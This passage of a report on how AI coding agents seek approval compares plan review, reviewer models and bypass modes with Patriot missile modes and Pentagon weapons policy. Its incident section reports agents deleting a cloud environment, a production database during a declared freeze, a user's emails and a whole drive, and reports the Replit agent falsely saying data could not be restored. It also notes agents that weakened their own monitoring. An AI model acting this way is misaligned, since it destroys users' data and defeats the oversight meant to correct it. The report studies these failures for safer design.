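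The best argument for keeping people in the approval process is that a person might have known whose files they were without anyone writing it down. This argument applies to the photo company, where the missing fact was that the test database shared a file store with the live service, but the engineer there did not know it either. These studies show that a reviewer model can fail badly on ambiguous requests, but neither tested people, so they don't show that a person clicking through prompts would do better.

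Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, agrees that auto mode is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions. In a post on the August results, he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on attacks. He had raised a more basic objection in March, writing that he did not trust AI-based protections because they are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different decisions. Yang and colleagues found such variation when they submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer model three times, and it let through 13, then 10, then 16.

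Willison would rather limit what the agent can reach by running it in a sandbox and denying it access to data or tools that could do harm. But, as Anthropic also acknowledges, someone then has to configure each new capability, and an agent often needs network access to be useful. An organisation can both limit an agent's reach and review its actions, but limits are the better choice for preventing damage that the organisation could never accept.

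### What an approval click proves

The engineer's click in configuration A proves that the harness presented a command and that someone with access to the session let it run, but it is weak evidence that the command was safe. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and reviewers approve all the safe ones. People who performed like Anthropic's testers would approve about 86 of the dangerous commands, so about 0.9% of approved commands would be dangerous, compared with 1% before review. A reviewer model that blocked 89% of dangerous commands would reduce that share to about 0.1%.

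The click also does not prove that the engineer understood the command, since the prompt may not have given enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 with uninformative approval prompts, which typically showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent products, found that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on one line. If that command runs a script, the user has to open the script to see what it does.

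Asking the engineer afterwards may not help much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people programming with an agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Yan's participants reported feeling strongly in control under every arrangement, including the one where they blocked the least.

Past approvals don't reliably show what someone will want in future, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A product that learned from these approvals could treat a tired user's habit as standing permission. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals have become a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate. In that case,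 configuration A is closer to configuration C than the company's records suggest.

### Why plan review may work better

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives once, before the work begins, and explains what the agent intends to do and why, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A permission prompt interrupts the user during the work and shows a single step, often in code.

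The difference shows that people engage more with plans, but not that they catch more harm. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another design or want more detail. People also choose when to use plan mode, and may choose it when they already intend to look closely. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of plans in another product, which required approval before any coding.

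People can also approve plans out of habit. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the result later or could reverse it. One had watched an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the work.

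A plan to "delete files that match no entry in the test database" would have looked sensible to the photo company's engineer, but it relied on a dangerous, unstated assumption that those files belonged to the test system. Felder and colleagues built a review tool, also called Waypoint, that makes the agent list its assumptions and the evidence for each. For the photo job, the list might have included "the test database has its own file store", with no evidence beside it, and the engineer could have rejected that line. In a study with 16 developers, people focused more on how the software should behave and how to verify it when they used the tool than when they used ordinary plan modes. They also felt more in control, although reviews took longer. The comparison did not measure whether they caught dangerous plans more often.

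Plan review might help most by getting the user to state limits that software can then enforce. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before starting a task. Yang and colleagues' results support this idea. When they reran all 128 tasks on the three products with the permitted scope written into the request, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

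Those limits work only if they settle some decisions in advance. Yan also tested a group who wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had no rules and decided on each action individually.

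Someone or something still has to check the individual actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. At the photo company, the engineer could approve a plan that covers only test files, an administrator could remove the agent's right to delete from the live store, and a reviewer model could check the remaining commands. The engineer would then make one decision with the relevant facts on the screen, instead of making dozens of decisions without those facts.

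## What has gone wrong when the setting was not what people thought?

The photo company is invented, but people have lost real data to agents when they thought some limit on the agent would hold. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough evidence to examine, though most of it comes from affected users, unnamed employees or companies defending their products.

### Kiro: permissions wider than anyone expected

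In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud division AWS what they spend, was interrupted for 13 hours in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The incident became widely known in February 2026, when the Financial Times published *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

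Amazon published a rebuttal the next day that disputed the cause but did not deny the deletion. It blamed a misconfigured role, which is a named set of permissions that an account can take on. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Neither side explicitly stated what is in the last row of this table, but it follows from the rest of each side's account.

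| Question | Sources of the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agent reach? | Whatever the engineer could, because AI tools got the operator's permissions | More than it should have, because of the misconfigured role |
| Who approved the deletion? | No second person, though engineers would normally need one | Not stated, but Kiro asks before any action by default |
| Did the agent matter? | Yes: engineers let it work "without intervention", and the result was foreseeable | No: the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand |
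| Who was at fault? | The engineers who left it alone, and the managers who let it skip the usual second approval | The engineer who used the role, and whoever configured it |

The accounts are compatible. The command would have failed if the role had had narrower permissions, and a second approver might have stopped it. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But the accident may have been less likely without an agent, because an engineer might have hesitated to delete a live system in order to repair it.

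"User error" also suggests that one engineer was careless. If an administrator assigned the role, the engineer may have only used the access they were given. Amazon was the provider, the deployer and the engineer's employer, so the fault lay within one company whichever account is right. If the engineer had worked for an outside customer, calling the incident "user error" would have shifted the blame from Amazon to that customer.

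Neither account identifies the mode. Kiro's editor runs in Autopilot by default. In that mode, according to Kiro's *Autopilot* page, the agent works through a task without asking at each step. Kiro's *Privacy and security* page makes an exception for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), which need approval unless the user has put them on a trusted list. In the command-line version, the agent must ask before doing anything except reading. Amazon's claim that Kiro asks before "any action" therefore fits the command line better than the editor, where ordinary file edits go ahead without approval. Amazon last updated the two editor pages in August 2026, so the defaults in December 2025 may have differed.

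The stricter mode, Supervised, might not have helped. According to Kiro's security documentation, it has the same permissions as Autopilot, shows users file edits after the agent has made them, and restores the old files if users reject the changes. Restoring files on a laptop does not bring back a deleted cloud environment. In both modes, shell commands on a trusted list run without approval, and a single asterisk on that list trusts every command. An engineer could therefore see "Supervised" on the screen while the agent ran any command without approval.

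Afterwards Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. Peer review supplies the second approval that the newspaper's sources said was missing. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that these measures are hard to reconcile with a claim of simple user error, but they conflict with it less than the article suggests, since peer review also catches users' mistakes. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

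The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, which Amazon told GeekWire happened outside AWS. In March 2026, after further outages in its retail business, Amazon decided to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes (Ars Technica, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed such changes as a factor in the outages until someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

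### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a platform that creates software from users' descriptions. He declared a code freeze, which bars all changes to the software, and by his own count told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent still deleted the production database, which according to SaaStr held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

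Lemkin wrongly believed that the freeze would hold and that the database he was experimenting on was separate from the live one. Replit used a single database for both, and the agent could write to it. This is nearly the photo company's situation, except that Lemkin had asked the agent not to change anything. He also couldn't switch to a safer mode that planned without acting, because Replit did not yet offer one.

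Most of the detail comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. In a post that Fortune (2025) quoted, he wrote that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible".

The agent's own explanation of why it deleted the data is poor evidence, because the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. In messages that Lemkin published, it said it had panicked when its queries returned no results, and many news reports repeated this as a confession. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). The Stack found the restore function described in Replit's introductory documentation.

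### Instructions and enforced settings

An instruction is text that the model reads. It can make the agent less likely to request a forbidden action, but if the agent requests it anyway, the harness runs it. An enforced setting is a check in the harness, or in the system the agent is acting on, that blocks or holds the request regardless of what the model has read. If a forbidden action would run when the agent requested it, the limit is only an instruction.

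Lemkin's freeze fails this test, even though he repeated it eleven times. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze and reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

Instructions are still useful because they can express limits that no code can check, such as leaving alone anything a customer might miss. A reviewer model that applies the user's typed limits, as Claude Code's does, falls between instructions and enforced settings, because the check still depends on a model understanding those limits. Enforced settings can also fail if someone sets the limits wrongly, as happened with the role at Amazon.

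Replit's main fix was to enforce a limit on what its agent can change. The agent now works on a development database and, according to Replit, "is not able to modify the production database". It can read production data only through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags the changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so at that point safety depends on the user reading the warning.

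In September 2025 Replit also introduced a plan mode, which disabled the agent's ability to change code when switched on (Sawers, 2025, *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*). Lemkin welcomed the idea but doubted that it amounted to a real code freeze. Replit has since partly returned to relying on instructions. Newer guidance on its planning and building page has users ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and tell the agent explicitly if they want no changes made. A user who relies on that instruction is in much the same position as Lemkin was, although the agent can no longer reach the live data.

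### OpenClaw: an instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other services, to suggest what to archive or delete from her main inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, as TechBriefly (2026) reported from her posts.

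OpenClaw had permission to delete mail and did so without an approval prompt. For email, it was in effect running in bypass mode, while Yue believed it would wait for her approval. She had some reason to believe this, since the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

Yue blamed compaction, the condensing of long sessions, which can also erase limits typed into Claude Code. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which quotes a TechCrunch report, she thought the size of the real inbox had triggered it. The condensed version no longer contained her instruction. If that is right, the weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the small test inbox never filled the agent's memory.

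This is Yue's own diagnosis, and she was unsure of part of it. Before the incident she had deleted instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files. She told another user that she might have missed some, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. On either explanation, whether the emails survived depended on which text was in the model's context at the time.

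Yue's first attempts to stop the agent failed for a similar reason. The stop commands she typed on her phone were also instructions, and the agent carried on. *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that she then ran to the computer and killed the agent's processes. This worked because a program that is not running cannot send requests. People who supervise an agent by watching it need to be able to kill its processes from the device they are watching on.

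Killing the processes ended that session but did not make "confirm first" an enforced rule. Yue's next request of that kind would have been no safer unless she or OpenClaw's developers also changed what the agent could do without approval.

### Antigravity: a mode that did what it was designed to do

On 27 November 2025 a photographer in Greece, who asked reporters to call him Tassos M, was building an app to sort his pictures with Google's coding agent, Antigravity. While clearing the project's cache (its temporary files), the agent ran a command that deleted everything on his D drive. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The command specified the whole drive instead of a folder, and its `/q` option turned off Windows' own request for confirmation.

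Turbo mode was on when Google Antigravity wiped Tassos's drive. The Register interviewed him, and its article *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes turbo mode as letting the agent execute commands without user input. Tassos named the mode in the title of the video he posted about the loss. Nothing confined the agent to the project folder. The deleted files bypassed the Recycle Bin and he could not recover them, though he had copies of most on another drive.

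What he believed is less certain. Techlomedia's *Google’s Antigravity AI wiped a full drive*, an article on a small technology site, reports that he expected Google's model to be clever enough to avoid serious mistakes. If so, he knew which mode was on and that it let the agent act without asking him, but he overestimated how much a good model would protect him. That would be a mild form of mode confusion, because he misjudged the mode's consequences. He was not a professional developer, and Google had advertised the product to hobbyists as well as professionals.

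Afterwards Tassos asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete the drive, and it replied, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that". He had asked only for help with an app, so the reply was right about what he wanted. But it was wrong about the setting, because Turbo mode had let the command run without asking him again. Reports of such incidents often use "permission" in both senses at once, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent bypassed a control or did something its settings allowed.

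Tassos accepted part of the blame and blamed Google for the rest, saying it had built a system with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". His complaint is reasonable, since a product can skip routine questions and still stop at a command to erase a whole drive, as Claude Code's check on such deletions shows. Google told The Register that it was investigating. The incident database opened its entry four months later and records no outcome. Another user reported a wiped drive in July 2026 in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, but that report is unconfirmed.

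### What would have prevented the losses

The agent did not change its own settings in any of the four cases, but OpenAI reported something close to that in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI's agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them.

Some products guard against this with enforced limits. Kiro asks the user before its agent writes to certain configuration files, in both Autopilot and Supervised modes. The documented list includes the file that sets which folders Kiro ignores and the one that connects it to outside tools. It does not include `permissions.yaml`, which holds Kiro's permission rules, although Kiro may protect that file in another way.

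The table sorts the four losses by what failed and compares two remedies.

| Incident | What failed | With narrower permissions | With an enforced approval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Permissions were too broad | The deletion fails | A colleague gets a chance to refuse |
| Replit | The rule was only an instruction, and test and live data shared a database | The agent can damage only test data | Lemkin learns that the freeze is not holding |
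| OpenClaw | The rule was only an instruction | The agent can suggest deletions but not make them | Yue learns that the agent is about to delete mail |
| Antigravity | The user misjudged what the mode could lead to | The command fails outside the project folder | Tassos sees the command but may not recognise the danger |

Narrower permissions would have prevented or contained all four losses even if nobody had noticed a problem. An approval prompt would have given someone a chance to notice. Lemkin and Yue would have had a better chance than Anthropic's hired testers, who saw many routine prompts, because they had asked for no actions at all. Any prompt would have been a sign to them that something was wrong, even if they could not read the command in it.

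Narrow permissions are harder to maintain when the job changes partway through. Yue did want some of her email deleted eventually. She could have given the agent read-only access while it drew up its suggestions, then granted permission to delete once she had read them, but she would have had to remember to revoke that permission afterwards.

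## What do weapons with manual and automatic modes show?

Armed forces have used weapons with switchable modes for decades. One well-documented example is Patriot, an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, which had two modes when the Army first deployed it in 1984. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the software finds and classifies objects on the radar, and the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

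*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode and what happened when it did. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot. He had warned against the automatic mode long before the accidents, so he has an interest in showing that he was right. However, an official investigation agreed with him on the main point.

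### How automatic became the normal mode

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the firing logic in Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational US system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The United States briefly deployed Safeguard in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave it permission to start, the computer would run most of the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable design for a nuclear war, when people would accept very high risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded skies, where its software is much more likely to mistake one object for another.

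Studies that Hawley worked on before and during Patriot's introduction suggested that its automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, because its "brittle" logic could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode. It stayed in the system anyway because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

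That guidance lost its influence in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews had to intercept Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, and the process was too fast and complex for a person to work through each step, so they switched to automatic. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but there was no accident. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident and began to rely on automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers and urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, but he did not persuade them. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

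The crews of 1991 had a good reason to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The mistake was to treat its success against those missiles as evidence that it was safe in general. Summer Yue made a similar inference when she connected OpenClaw to her real inbox because it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

### The two shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, investigated the system's performance in the war and published a short summary of its classified report.

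The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot's software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but it could defend itself against such missiles, so the rules allowed the shot. Neither Hawley nor the Board's summary specifies whether the system fired by itself or an operator authorised the launch. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, so requiring their approval might not have saved the Tornado.

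The second was a US Navy F-18. Hawley's account allows a reconstruction in five steps:

1. After the Tornado was lost, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They had units put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the system in automatic mode.
2. Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar.
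3. The tactical director, who was coordinating several units from battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The director wanted to prepare for a launch, not to start one.
4. The units were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The system already had a target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it could.
5. Near the expected position of the target, the interceptor turned on its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile, but it did find the F-18, and it destroyed the aircraft.

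The Board gives a slightly different account in its summary, saying that the aircraft itself was classified as a ballistic missile. It also cautions that the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what had failed.

The order to ready the launchers is a clear case of mode confusion. Hawley thinks that the tactical director either did not know the units were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what readying the launchers would do in that mode. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers and left the decision to fire with an operator. Claude Code has a milder version of this problem, a shortcut that can approve a plan when the user means to back out of it.

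The improvised safeguard made the confusion more dangerous. Standby blocked the launchers without changing the mode, so once it was lifted, nothing else prevented a launch at a false target. The photo company's engineer could create the same danger by leaving an agent in bypass mode and turning off its network access to protect the cloud store. If the agent kept retrying its deletion command, the command would succeed when the engineer reconnected the network to look at the files. The engineer could avoid this by switching to Manual mode before reconnecting.

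The tactical director was also giving orders to units whose mode someone else may have set. A mode display at a unit's console can't correct a mistaken belief at headquarters unless headquarters can see it too. Someone following a Claude Code session on a phone has the same problem if the phone doesn't show that the computer has entered bypass mode.

### How rare targets make automatic firing dangerous

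Patriot did its assigned job well in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board, units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But those nine missiles arrived over 30 days in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

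Hawley counts 11 engagements, apparently the nine missiles and the two aircraft. The software led to a wrongful shootdown on only about one flight in 20,000, but two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The second rate is so much higher because there were so few real targets.

This table shows how the proportion changes with the number of missiles and the quality of the software. Only the top row describes real events. The other rows assume that the system engages every missile.

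| Situation | Enemy missiles | Friendly flights | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of engagements against friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 2 | 18% |
| A much heavier attack, same software | 900 | 41,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Iraq, with a tenth of the error rate | 9 | 41,000 | 0.2 on average | 2% |

Automatic mode makes more sense in a heavy missile attack because nearly every engagement is against a real missile and a person may be too slow to authorise each one. The same mode with the same software was a poor choice in Iraq. The Board similarly described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks rather than to the conditions of that war.

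The flight count is only a rough measure. Some flights never came near a Patriot unit, while several units may have observed other flights many times. The Board estimated that units could have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, which would make the error rate per observation even lower.

The same arithmetic applies when AI agents search a large collection for a few things to delete. Suppose the photo company has a million live customer photos and 100 real leftovers, and an agent mistakes one live photo in 10,000 for a leftover. It classifies 99.99% of the live photos correctly, but if it finds all the leftovers, its deletion list contains 100 live photos and 100 leftovers, so half its deletions would be wrong. A test of the agent's accuracy across the whole store wouldn't reveal this, so the company would need to check a sample of the deletion list.

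The automatic mode was only part of the problem in Iraq. The Board also blamed weak communication between air-defence units and the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. A Patriot unit could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Better identification might have saved an aircraft in either mode, and without it an operator could have approved the same mistaken shot.

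### The reprimand and the repairs

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case. It found that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and that the director should have done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, under commanders who also believed the system was reliable. He doubts that the launch crew even knew for certain that they had hit an F-18.

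Hawley's objection is the stronger argument about prevention. The director failed to abort after other people had adopted the automatic mode, shortened the training and used standby as a safeguard without changing the mode. Reprimanding the director would not have corrected any of those decisions. The board still had a point, because a power to abort is useless if nobody is expected to use it, and Hawley's objection doesn't settle whether the director could reasonably have stopped the missile.

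After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The rule succeeded in limiting the system's reach, but it also made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no losses. Hawley reports that similar limits were still in place in 2017.

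The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But the training did not become much longer, and incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He doubts that even good training would help much, because people are bad at staying alert through long uneventful periods and then intervening correctly within seconds.

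Patriot already operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley argues that nobody had clearly defined the term, and that developers and commanders considered the requirement met if a person was sitting at the console.

### The Pentagon's rule for weapons with two modes

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current framework comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version that took effect in January 2023. It defines these categories:

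| Category | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Once activated, the weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected |
| Autonomous | Once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | An autonomous weapon designed so that operators can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage |

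An operator-supervised weapon is therefore a kind of autonomous weapon. Adding a stop button to an autonomous weapon does not make it semi-autonomous. Patriot would count as operator-supervised in its automatic mode and as semi-autonomous in its semi-automatic mode.

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official responsible for research joins them for the first, and the official responsible for acquisition joins them for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stop or ask for more input if it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

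The directive requires this review for "weapon systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation", so a manufacturer can't avoid it by promising that crews will normally use the semi-autonomous mode. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to assess a product with both Manual and bypass modes as one that can act without approval.

A flow chart in the directive shows which weapons can skip the senior review. An earlier approval may already cover the weapon, or the department may intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. There are also exemptions for:

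- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by engaging equipment, such as missiles, in attacks that are very fast or very large;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A system like Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption for defending bases, even in automatic mode. The exemption is understandable because waiting for approval during an attack on a base may get people killed. But it depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, so it can fail to account for a change in surroundings. In Iraq, a system designed for heavy attacks spent most of its time monitoring friendly aircraft.

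Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's general requirements. Their controls must show trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take, and must give clear feedback on the system's status. A display that met this standard at battalion level might have shown the tactical director that readying the launchers would cause one to fire.

The directive also covers changes to a weapon's modes. When developers change the software after initial operational testing, further tests must identify any new "operating states". The Pentagon's testing office can require extra tests of each new state, and a new test of the whole system if the change affects how the weapon moves between states. A similar rule would be useful for AI agents, because their providers often change how sessions enter and leave a mode. A provider that retested only the modes could miss a danger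 in the switch between them.

Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption does not cover. This rule is stricter than leaving the choice to the crew, but it does not disable the automatic mode. Like the 1984 guidance, it depends on people following it unless the weapon's designers also build in a lock.

### Gaps in the definitions

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended" to do, so a weapon can fit both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on whether to attack. The article notes that only doctrine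 and policy now keep some capable weapons in the semi-autonomous category.

Under the flow chart, such a weapon could skip the senior review if the department intended to use it only with an operator selecting the targets. The dual-mode rule would apply if the department also intended to use the weapon in an autonomous mode. In effect, the directive covers the most autonomous mode the department intends to use, even if the weapon is capable of more autonomy. If the department later decided to let the weapon choose its own targets, the weapon should go back for review, but someone would have to recognise that decision as a change and submit the weapon.

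Just Security also asks what counts as a "specific target group". If a commander selects a formation of enemy tanks and launches a swarm of drones, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, may the drones hunt for individual tanks nearby that seem to belong to the group? The article suggests that the Pentagon has also left it unclear whether a category as broad as "any armoured vehicle" would qualify. The directive is clearer than that, since it says that a general class or a particular model of tank is not a specific group, but it does not resolve the case of the scattered formation.

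The same problem can arise when a user approves an AI agent's request to delete "these leftover files" and the folder's contents change before the command runs. If the user approved a fixed list, the agent has to ask again. If the user approved a description, the agent decides which files now fit it, and the user has approved less than the record suggests.

Even officials responsible for such weapons have misunderstood the policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, cites an Army colonel who worked on requirements for defences against drones. The colonel said in 2021 that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point, but it did not. The directive requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the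 use of force", and a commander might exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to activate a weapon. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, quoted the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz as saying that the 2023 version did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

Basing the rule on a weapon's most autonomous intended mode is sensible, but it is hard to tell from outside how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department was saying little about its reviews nine months after the revision, and there is little public evidence of how officials apply the rule.

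### The 2026 update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not mention the dual-mode rule. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but also for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could disagree about whether a senior review is such a barrier. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update and, if so, whether it kept the dual-mode rule.

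Congress may settle part of the question. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring ways for operators to intervene and take manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. After the 1991 war, such a repository might have turned anecdotes about Patriot's near misses into evidence that was harder to ignore.

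### Which lessons apply to AI agents

These weapons show most clearly that people will use an available mode when it solves an urgent problem, even if the original guidance discouraged it. Patriot's automatic mode went from discouraged to normal after one war. Users of AI agents face milder pressures, such as a deadline or a tiresome series of prompts, but many Claude Code sessions still start in bypass mode. An organisation that never wants its staff to use a mode should disable it.

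Differences in time pressure are a reason not to copy the weapons rules too closely. Patriot needs an automatic mode because a crew may have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile, and Hawley himself supports high automation against mass attacks. An engineer clearing out a test database can usually wait for someone to check what will be deleted. The directive's exemption for urgent defence might suit an agent that disconnects a computer during a cyberattack, but it would not justify letting an agent delete old files unattended. Even in the military, the directive would not cover the cyberattack case, because it excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities.

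Most users of AI agents also have no training comparable to a weapon operator's. The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators understand a weapon's capabilities. Patriot crews had passed their Army training and still trusted the software too much. A provider can't assume that an agent's users have read a manual, so the case for clear displays and enforced limits is stronger for agents than for weapons. Any defence that the user should have known what a mode would do is also weaker.

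Agents have no close equivalent to the military chain of command. The Air Force could withdraw Patriot's authority to fire with a single decision. An administrator can do something similar through managed settings, but only within one organisation and only if those settings apply to every session. The provider can change the default for thousands of organisations at once. Under the White House memorandum, national security agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A civilian customer could ask for a narrower term requiring the provider to give notice before changing a default mode or adding a new way to enter a mode.

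Under the directive, three senior officials decide whether a weapon with a particular set of modes may enter service, but they do not review each shot. Reviewing every action would be even less practical for AI agents. Patriot made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, while a single agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a day, too many for three officials to review. A company could instead decide whether to approve an agent with a bypass mode before giving it access to customer data.

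## What do factories and process plants do about switchable modes?

Operators in process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, routinely switch equipment between modes, so engineers have had to design how the switch happens as well as the modes themselves. Factories and plants also have rules about who may switch modes, what else must change when someone turns a protection off, and how to make sure it comes back on.

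### One tank, three modes

Take a tank that drains through a valve. A flow controller, which is a small program, can move the valve in three modes:

- **Manual:** the operator sets the valve, say to 40% open, and it stays there whatever happens to the level in the tank.
- **Automatic:** the operator sets a target flow, say 20 litres a second, and the controller moves the valve to reach it.
- **Cascade:** the operator sets a target level for the tank. A second controller compares it with the actual level and keeps adjusting the target flow, which the first controller follows.

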